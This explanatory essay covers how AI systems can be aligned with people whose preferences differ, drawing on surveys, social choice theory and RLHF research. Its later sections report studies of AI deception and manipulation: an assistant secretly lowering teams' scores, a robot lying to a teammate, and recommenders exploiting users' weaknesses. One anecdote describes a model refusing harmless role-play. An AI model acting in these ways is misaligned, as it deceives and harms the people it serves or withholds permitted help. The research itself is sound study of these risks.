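| Have guardrails against harmful content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Take positions and influence users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that nearly half the participants (49%) asked for, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or cite its sources, and a few wanted it to state unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. An AI that follows expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and seem biased to others. In one PRISM conversation, a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

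Participants disagreed about how human an AI should seem. Some wanted warmth and emotional support, and one thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way". Others wanted the AI to keep its distance or found human-like behaviour creepy. Many attached conditions that a comparison between two replies can't record, for instance that the AI should sound human only when asked.

These counts are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the participants were English-speaking online workers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, had usable ratings from 1,396 people, who were born in 75 countries but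 lived in only 35. The disagreements about human-likeness and guardrails are real, but their size in the wider population is unknown.

### Conflicts that individual treatment can't settle

Many of these differences cause no conflict if a system can treat people separately. It can be chatty with one user and terse with another, comfort a believer and an atheist each in their own terms, and let each resident of the care home choose their own hours in the common room. The difficulty in these cases is learning what each person wants, so better prediction helps directly.

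Different needs are harder to meet when people share their surroundings. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, imagines a household AI that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Even if the AI knows exactly what each of them wants, it has only one living room to heat and one evening to plan. If the grandparent is comfortable at 24°C and the teenager at 18°C, a setting of 21°C may suit neither. The family could take turns, vote or average their preferences, but at any given time at least one of them won't have the temperature they prefer.

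People also have wishes about how others live. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that such wishes can make two modest principles incompatible. One principle lets each person decide some purely personal matter, such as what to read. The other requires that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom he called the Prude and the Lewd:

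| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would rather read the book himself than let the Lewd enjoy it, and the Lewd would like the book to broaden the Prude's outlook. If each controls his own reading, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the Prude reads it", because the Prude prefers not to read it, and "the Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because the Lewd wants to read it. But both prefer "the Prude reads it" to "the Lewd reads it", so the ranking is circular and every outcome is worse than some other.

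The example also shows a limit on making everyone glad. If nobody has read the book yet, the Prude already has his favourite outcome, so any change makes him worse off. An AI could break the circle by ignoring wishes about other people's reading, but it would then give the book to the Lewd, which is the outcome the Prude likes least.

The division over guardrails has the same structure. A user who dislikes violent content can ask for a filter on his own account without affecting anyone else. But one PRISM participant instructed the AI not to help terrorists, which restricts other people, and another wrote that the AI "should never refuse to discuss a certain topic". Separate settings can't satisfy both. There are good reasons to side with the first participant when lives are at stake, but the second still loses something. Guardrails can also block harmless requests. One participant wanted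 to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and reported that the model refused to play the parent.

Rank creates a different sort of conflict, because high positions are scarce by definition. If all 30 students in a class want to be among the best three, at least 27 will be disappointed, however well the teacher understands them and however much they all improve.

More kinds of achievement can ease the competition. If there were ten rankings, in chess, baking, running and so on, and people's abilities in them were unrelated, about 65% of people would reach the top tenth of at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If the top places were spread evenly, everyone could. This works only for people who care about the ranking in which they do well, so winning at chess will give little comfort to someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours.

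### Shared needs and greater abundance

The usual reply is that people agree about the most important things. Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that an AI should learn the values that evolution has given nearly everyone. Almost all people want humanity to survive, care about fairness, and like parks, flowers and mild weather. Dearnaley describes these values as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes clearly and leaves others unranked. Human survival ranks above extinction, for example, but evolved values don't determine exactly how a society should balance individual freedom against social cohesion. The ordering doesn't settle the questions people disagree about, and many different societies are compatible with it.

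Well-being research supports the idea of shared needs. Using polls from 123 countries, the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener reported in 2011 that people who had met needs such as food, safety, company and respect tended to report greater well-being across world regions. Miller is sceptical about aligning an AI with humanity as a whole, but says that most people in most cultures consider murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade.

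But people can share a need and still want different amounts. Dearnaley lists a temperature of around 75°F (24°C) as something humans commonly like, but people who share an office can easily argue over a few degrees either way. All three residents of the care home need company, and the schedule still fails two of them. Commenters on the essay object that evolution also gave people ambition, a desire to dominate and loyalty to their own tribe. Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible but untested hypotheses. The shared core is most useful for ruling out disasters, which nearly everybody would reject anyway, and much less useful for choosing between arrangements that most people could live with.

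Greater abundance would settle some of the remaining conflicts. In the comments on Miller's essay, one reader argues that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, starting with a cure for people dying of cancer. Another suggests that conflict shrinks as scarcity does. In the household example, a larger home with a thermostat in every room would confine the argument about temperature to the living room. Miller answers that people disagree even about apparent benefits. He thinks billions of people regard death as natural and necessary, and might see an AI that invented regenerative medicine as dystopian. He gives no source for that number, and someone who opposes life extension in general may still accept treatment for their own cancer.

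Abundance can't put more than a tenth of people in the top tenth, and it doesn't remove the Prude's wish to control what the Lewd reads. It can still make people glad on net if their other gains are large enough. Suppose a new arrangement gives a woman better health and more free time, worth 20 points to her, but takes away a high-status position worth 5. She is glad on net by 15 points. If the position were worth 30 points to her, she would be 10 points worse off. The hardest people to satisfy are those with a single wish about other people that outweighs everything else, such as a parent who would give up any comfort to stop a daughter marrying outside the faith. If the daughter wants that marriage just as badly, no amount of wealth will make both of them glad unless the parent has a change of heart.

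## What is lost when different people's preferences are combined?

When developers combine many people's comparisons into one score, they lose track of who made each choice and how much it mattered to that person. The resulting reward model can give a higher score to a reply that most people slightly prefer than to one that a minority badly needs. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't necessarily fix this.

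Suppose 100 people compare replies A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit, forty prefer B by 5 units, and everyone always picks the reply they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score about 0.4 points higher than B's. Yet B's supporters would gain 200 units in total if B were chosen, while A's supporters would gain only 60 if A were chosen. A reward model can't learn this difference from the comparisons, because they would be identical if the forty preferred B by only a tenth of a unit, for a total gain of 4.

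Preference data contain more information about how much people care when their choices are inconsistent. If everyone chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the sixty people who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while the forty who strongly prefer B would pick it more than 99% of the time. B would then win 56% of all comparisons and get the higher score. But this effect soon levels off as preferences get stronger, because nobody can pick a reply more than 100% of the time. If 70 people preferred A by 1 unit and 30 preferred B by 50, A would still win about 51% of comparisons, even though the total strength of preference would be 70 units for A and 1,500 for B.

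### Preference training as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that training a reward model on many people's preferences is in effect an election. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most students and badly harms those who need the money.

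The election follows a rule called the Borda count. In its usual form, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Equivalently, an option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs ranks replies in the order of their Borda counts.

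This rule can produce surprising results. Suppose developers add a third reply, C. The sixty rank the replies A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer A to B and nobody's first choice is C. The change happens to favour the reply with the larger total benefit, but the strength of people's preferences did not cause it. A different third reply could have helped A instead, so the winner depends partly on which other replies developers showed.

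The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the sixty pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. A rater working alone has little influence and may not know what the others prefer, but an organised group could use this tactic to steer a reward model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda counts rank replies by average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few students and hardly at all to the rest. A Borda count gives every comparison the same weight, however much is at stake for the person making it. The researchers also warn that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences.

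### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations, of this ratio:

best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the benefit they could have had. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited data. Each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1. People choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities and a shared β, which measures how reliably they pick the better option. The inconsistent version of the A and B example fits these assumptions with β = 5 if A's supporters get 0.2 more utility from A than from B, and B's supporters get 1 more from B than from A.

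If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible replies. The table gives this limit for several values of β. It also gives the highest distortion that RLHF can reach when developers don't require the trained model to stay close to its starting point. DPO gives the same results as RLHF in this analysis.

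| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. In it, 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from every reply except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority nearly always picks the special reply, and the majority picks the alternative about 62% of the time, so the special reply wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other replies are also evenly split. The special reply has an average benefit of 0.20 and the others only 0.08, but a method that uses only the comparisons can do little better than guess which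 reply has the highest average.

If developers collected several comparisons from each person and recorded who made them, they might notice that the same 20% of people always pick the special reply. Standard RLHF ignores who made each comparison, so the limit still applies to it.

RLHF does much worse when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require. Suppose that nearly every comparison includes a popular reply, C, which the starting model almost never writes. Most people like C a lot, A a little and B not at all, while a tiny minority likes only B. A seldom beats C, but B beats C whenever a member of the minority judges, so B can end up with a higher score than A. Training can't make C common without moving the model too far from its starting point, so it favors B over A, even though almost nobody wants B. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion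 grows exponentially with β.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), avoids this failure. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, instead of scoring each reply. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion never exceeds the values in the table's third column, even when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

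These figures describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. They also depend on the strong assumption that everyone shares the same β, which means the analysis treats a consistent chooser as someone with strong preferences. Someone who is decisive by temperament would therefore count for more than someone equally affected who hesitates.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Instead of one score per reply, a reward model can learn a range. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions of this approach, which they call distributional preference learning. In one of them, each reply has a mean score μ and a spread s, and

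P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the σ in the Bradley–Terry formula. A large spread is a sign that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply.

Researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In models trained on only one kind of judgement, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two kinds without labelling them, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected that the raters were applying different standards.

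Developers can use the spread in a reply's scores to make a model more cautious. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful reply to each with a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method preferred it 32.1% of the time when judged by average scores, but 13.4% of the time when judged by scores near the bottom of each reply's range. That version was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness with either kind of score, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

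Scoring replies by the low end of their range works well when the objectors are right, as they are about harmful replies. But it can give a small group of objectors something close to a veto, and the range doesn't show whether their objection justifies one.

A simpler option is to train on every rater's answer instead of only the majority vote. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged replies to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed about the same reply in 85.3% of cases. Training on all the ratings reduced the toxicity of models' replies about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of this gain may come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to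 one. Lower toxicity also doesn't prove that the models served more people's preferences.

Ali and colleagues used a five-point scale, which reduced toxicity about 22% more than a two-point scale. A scale lets people express how strongly they feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical utilities, unlike one fitted to comparisons, recovers the average benefit. But averaging ratings assumes people use the scale in the same way. Black participants rated the replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. They may have seen more awareness in the replies or given high ratings more readily.

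### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result for single reward models. They compare how well a group fares under the shared model with how well it would fare under one trained for that group alone. The group's loss has a lower bound of the form

loss ≥ c · ε · (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c combines several technical constants. If there are two groups, with 80% and 20% of the population, (1 − η) is 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so the bound is four times as high for the minority. The theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable but doesn't show that it is large.

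Their experiments suggest that it can be. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, trained one reward model on both, and varied how much of the data came from each group.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

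Once one group was twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than guessing, which would score 50%. At 10 to 1, it was wrong about the minority more often than right.

The proposed remedy first sorts people into groups. The program starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains the language model to maximise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. This max-min objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions.

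For one pair of simulated groups, the max-min model's replies beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. For a model trained in the ordinary way on data split 10 to 1, the rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. The second group, which was the minority, gained a great deal from the max-min method, and the majority apparently lost nothing. But GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the replies, and the test used only 50 prompts. Real groups' preferences may also conflict more directly.

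Averaging assumes that developers can compare the size of one person's gains with another's. Max-min training also assumes that they can compare how well off each group is to begin with, because they need to find the worst-off group. Comparisons between replies don't reveal this. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change any prediction about which replies the group prefers, but it makes the group look better off, so the result depends on where developers set each group's zero point.

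Another way to protect groups is to judge each one by its own standard. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that extends the guarantee for NLHF to every group in a list at once. It compares what each group receives with the best single mixture of replies for that group, so it never weighs one group's gain against another's, though it still adds up gains within each group. The groups can overlap, so an elderly Brazilian woman may belong to separate groups for her age, sex and country, even though she receives only one reply.

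The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF, which means that group could have been about 28% better off than it was under NLHF. Using the algorithm requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and the algorithm helps most when members of a group like the same things. Section 5's figures on patience suggest that nationality alone would often be a poor way to choose the groups.

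### Giving each person a different answer

If a system can give people different replies, it may not need to combine their preferences. The table applies four rules to the original example, assigning a value of 0 to the reply each person likes less.

| Rule | Reply | Gain for each of the 60 | Gain for each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | A | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Highest total | B | 0 | 5 | 200 |
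| Max-min | A five times in six, otherwise B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 83 |
| Personalisation | Each person's favourite | 1 | 5 | 260 |

Personalisation gives the highest total, and nobody does better under any other rule. It also doesn't require comparing people's gains, because no one has to give anything up.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that averaging preferences overrides those of the minority. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everybody. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem of 1950, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two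 options shouldn't depend on a third, which the Borda count violated when reply C was added. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, but it supports the point that every way of combining preferences involves a choice of values.

One objection to personal models is that today's models already satisfy hundreds of millions of users. Gârbacea replies that these users have nothing better to compare them with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Another is that personal models would cost too much. Gârbacea replies that developers can store each user's adjustments as a small add-on, and that one existing system serves thousands of add-ons from a single graphics processor. Critics also doubt that people's preferences are stable enough to learn. Gârbacea argues that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good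 system would treat these differently from preferences that change with the situation.

The reply about satisfaction gives a reason to think that some people are badly served, but not that a personalised model would know what they want. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. But when Peng and colleagues gave a model people's answers to more than 500 questions, its predictions about unfamiliar topics hardly improved. Personalisation probably works best for things a system can observe often, such as the length and style of the answers a user likes.

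A further objection is that society needs shared standards, and that nobody could audit billions of differently behaved models. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalisation", which sorts behaviour into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
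| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

This division is sensible, but someone still has to set the boundaries, and people disagree about where they belong, as the PRISM participants did when they argued over guardrails. Gârbacea proposes settling the boundaries through open deliberation and procedures for challenging them, much as legal systems do. The division makes the problem of combining preferences smaller, but the problem remains for the rules that matter most. Detailed knowledge of individuals also makes manipulation easier, a risk that Gârbacea considers manageable.

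### Asking which values are wiser

Where people need a common rule, they can give reasons as well as votes. Klingefjord and colleagues built a method on this idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good reply, not whether they are for or against abortion. The answers go onto "values cards". One card might describe giving the girl clear guidance from her faith, and another helping her work out what her faith means to her.

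The method then records which card people consider wiser in that context. Each entry in the resulting "moral graph" consists of a context and two cards, the second judged wiser than the first. Someone who wrote the card about clear guidance could decide that the other card keeps what mattered in theirs and adds something theirs lacked. Two people who would vote differently on abortion might agree on which card is wiser.

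The moral graph rests on the assumption that people can recognise a better value even if it isn't their own, and it involves no comparison of gains. This allows a majority to endorse a value that mainly helps a minority, such as telling every student about financial aid. But it protects the minority only if other people understand what the minority has at stake. People can also disagree about which value is wiser, and someone must then decide how to combine their judgements. If most people consider value B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, the graph contains a cycle, as combined preferences can.

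*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents the moral graph as an example of a "thick model of value". Such models specify what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, much as a grammar sets what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. One rule is that a value must be part of living well, not merely a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" would not qualify.

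Edelman and colleagues also object that a preference doesn't reveal the reason behind it, and they apply this objection to public disagreements. When one group ranks free speech above protection from harmful speech and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings make a disagreement about reasons look like a difference in taste, and a rule that only counts preferences leaves the groups nothing to discuss.

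Plain-language principles have a different weakness. The principle "be helpful" doesn't specify whether a model should respond to a student with a take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Principles collected from the public may also be slogans, such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values", that show which side people are on more clearly than what they care about. Clifford and colleagues found that language models often applied the same written principle differently, which supports part of this criticism.

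The paper's wider claim is that institutions need the same treatment as AI systems. A social media platform reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to "daily active users", which its investors then reduce to quarterly revenue. An AI could serve the platform's goal perfectly and still not give the user meaningful connection.

The case against preferences and plain text is stronger than the case for replacing them with thick models. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Klingefjord is a core contributor to their paper, so its support for the moral graph is not independent. Any rule about what counts as a value is also a normative assumption. For example, someone who grew up poor might well regard acquiring wealth as part of living well.

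### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to combine people's views. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and compared their views with its Model Spec. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each, and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

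On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An 80% average can hide a dissatisfied minority. For example, it could result from 80 people agreeing 90% of the time and 20 people agreeing 40% of the time. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

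To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model suggest new wording and check whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

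The survey concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so it largely avoided the problem of weighing a minority's strong preferences against a majority's mild ones. A ranking of four replies shows their order but not how strongly a participant preferred one to another. Strong feelings could influence the outcome only through the written explanations and the judgement of OpenAI's staff. The staff also considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single reply, such as a permissive rule allowing large-scale political persuasion.

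OpenAI accepts that no single default will suit everyone, and suggests it could eventually offer several, each reflecting a different perspective. That would help with tone and some contested topics. But the Model Spec ranks its instructions by authority, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the rules near the top, which users can't adjust themselves.

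## Does knowing what people value make it easier to manipulate them?

Knowing what people value, and where their judgement fails, can make them easier to manipulate. But experiments on AI persuasion suggest that an AI can change many people's minds with little or no information about them as individuals, mainly by making a lot of claims quickly. Such knowledge probably matters more in systems that choose what people see, such as video recommenders, though much of the evidence for this comes from a simulation.

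Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it. Knowledge of what people care about is dual-use, meaning that it serves harmful ends as readily as helpful ones. If a man worries constantly about his heart, a friend can use this knowledge to persuade him to see a doctor, and a salesman can use it to sell him useless pills.

### Preferences, irrationalities and behaviour

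In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) distinguish between knowing a person's preferences, their irrationalities (any departures from perfectly rational choice) and their policy (what they would do in every situation).

Suppose a café customer is trying to lose weight but can't resist food that is in front of him. If the owner knows only that he wants to lose weight, she has to offer him something he values, such as a good salad. If she knows only his weakness, she can put cake beside the till. If she knows his whole policy, she can predict what he will buy at any price and in any layout, without understanding why.

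For an AI that has limited power and doesn't share people's goals, Gorman and Armstrong consider knowledge of preferences the safest, knowledge of the policy more dangerous, and knowledge of irrationalities alone the most dangerous. An AI that knows only what people want must offer them a decent trade to achieve its own goals, but one that knows only their weaknesses can exploit them and give nothing in return.

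It is hard to teach an AI what people value, which is the safest kind of knowledge, without also teaching it more dangerous kinds. People's preferences explain much of what they do, so a system that learns those preferences also gets better at predicting their behaviour. Methods that infer values from behaviour must start with a model of people's mistakes, so the AI gets the most dangerous kind of knowledge first. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that an AI learn values directly.

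A small experiment with 25 teams of people supports the claim that predicting behaviour is enough to do harm. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped each team for ten rounds of a task and then tried to lower its score for fifteen. The assistant planned its attack using a cognitive model of how people make decisions for 12 teams, and a model that had learned to predict people from data for the other 13. It did significantly more damage with the learned model. With the cognitive model, the teams' scores were not significantly below those predicted from their first ten rounds. The result fits the café example, since the more harmful assistant predicted people better, without an explicit theory of how they make decisions.

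### A simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to compare these kinds of knowledge. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features people might care about, such as genre, storyline and characters. Five more describe tricks that hold attention, such as cliff-hangers. The user has ten corresponding numbers, five for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks.

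The quantity Δ_R² measures how badly a video fits the user's tastes. It is the sum of the squared differences on the five taste features, so a video that is 0.1 away from the user on each of them has a Δ_R² of 5 × 0.1² = 0.05. Δ_p² measures the fit with the user's weaknesses in the same way. The probability that the user watches to the end is

P(watched) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

A good fit with the user's weaknesses therefore raises this probability just as much as a good fit with the user's tastes. But the user benefits only from the second:

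user's reward for watching = 10 − 100·Δ_R²

Doing something else instead has a reward of 0, so a video is worth the user's time only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. The table applies the two formulas to a documentary that suits the user's tastes and a cliff-hanger that suits the user's weaknesses.

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Probability of watching to the end | User's reward for watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
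| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.6 | 52% | +5 |
| Cliff-hanger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | −20 |

A recommender optimized for completed views picks the cliff-hanger, although the user would be better off with the documentary or no video at all.

Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users and averaged the results. When the recommender knew users' tastes and weaknesses, they finished about 77% of its videos, and the average reward was about −2.4. With an "aligned" recommender, which always picked the video that best fitted the user's tastes, users finished only about 46% of the videos, but the average reward was about +3. Both systems knew the users' tastes, and the difference in reward came from the goals their designers had given them.

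The other versions started with less information and learned from which videos the user finished. One given no information about the user began with a success rate below 40% and gradually improved. Versions given only the user's tastes or only the user's weaknesses were equally successful at getting videos watched. But the version given the tastes did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned the weaknesses, while the version given the weaknesses started as the most harmful and became less so as it learned the tastes. Both moved towards a reward of −2.4.

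A system's existing data can become more useful if the system starts to interpret it. The simulated recommenders recorded only whether the user finished a video, but a person would also notice where the user stopped and guess what had put them off. In another version of the simulation, each rejected video revealed one of the user's ten numbers. That recommender began as badly as the one with no information about the user, but soon did almost as well as the one with full information. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a real system could make a similar jump if it learned to interpret data it had been collecting for years.

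### Are weaknesses more dangerous to know than values?

The simulation illustrates Gorman and Armstrong's ranking of the dangers but doesn't test it independently, because they assumed that tastes and tricks affect viewing equally and that only tastes benefit the user. Given those assumptions, a recommender that starts with knowledge of the tricks is bound to do more harm than one that starts with knowledge of the tastes.

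The size of the harm also depends on numbers they chose. If users finish 77% of the videos, the two mismatches add up to about 0.26, or about 0.13 each, because the formula treats them alike. Each mismatch is just above the break-even point of 0.1, so users lose a little on average. If the break-even point were 0.15, the same recommendations would leave users slightly better off than if they had done something else, but they would still gain much less than from the aligned recommender.

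The simulation may understate the harm in one respect, because it treats a trick as neutral for the user, whereas real tricks can waste time or distort what people want. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some clicks came from people having trouble finding what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would learn to make the search harder.

A more basic difficulty is that deciding which features are tastes and which are tricks requires a normative assumption. The simulation counts cliff-hangers as tricks, but many people enjoy them. A developer who wants to teach an AI people's values without teaching it their weaknesses must first separate the two, and the resulting list would itself identify the weaknesses.

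Knowing about people's weaknesses can also prevent harm. The imaginary smart pantry that kept ordering Doritos harmed its owner because it treated a weakness as a preference. A pantry that identified the weakness could have kept buying small bags. The café owner would also need to know about the customer's weakness to help him by moving the cake away from the till.

Knowing what people value can also be dangerous, because someone can offer them a decent trade and be lying. A fraudster who learns that a widow longs for company can pretend to fall in love with her. Her need for company is not irrational, and her decisions may be reasonable given what he has told her. The argument that an AI must offer people something they value holds only if they can check that they will get it.

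Even an AI that shares a person's goal may have a reason to manipulate them. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a robot and a person searching a building for earthquake victims. The robot falsely reports that one area is clear so that the person will search elsewhere, which divides up the search without discussion. It can plan this lie only because it has a model of the person's beliefs. When the researchers asked 147 people about such cases, opinion split into two camps, for and against. People were about as willing to accept a robot lying to a human teammate as a person doing so, and were more willing to accept lies told to a robot.

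The ranking is therefore a reasonable warning about systems that maximise attention, but it is a poor general rule for what an AI should be allowed to learn. In the simulation and these examples, the outcome depended more on the system's goal and on whether people could check its claims than on what it had learned.

### Does an AI persuade better when it knows the listener?

Experiments on people have mostly studied persuasion, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation. They can still show whether an AI influences people more when it has information about them.

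Early results conflicted. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to people's demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that stronger models might do better.

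Part of the conflict may come from what researchers measure. Some of the gains that Matz and colleagues reported were in how persuasive people found a message, which is different from whether it changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

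*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for personalisation. In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate, relative to debating a person who lacked this information.

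| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

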